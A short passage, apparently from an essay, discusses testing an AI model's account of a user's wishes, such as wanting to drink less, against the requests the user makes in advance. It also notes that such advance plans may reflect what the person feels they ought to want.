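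Prediction can still help with such accounts if the company tests them on choices users make in advance. On Sunday evening, the man who wants to drink less might ask the assistant to leave bars out of its suggestions for the week, or to book an early gym class for Saturday. "You want to cut down on alcohol" should predict those requests, even if it fails to predict where he goes on Friday. But people can also plan according to what they feel they ought to want, so his choices on Sunday can't show whether he wants to drink less or only feels he should.
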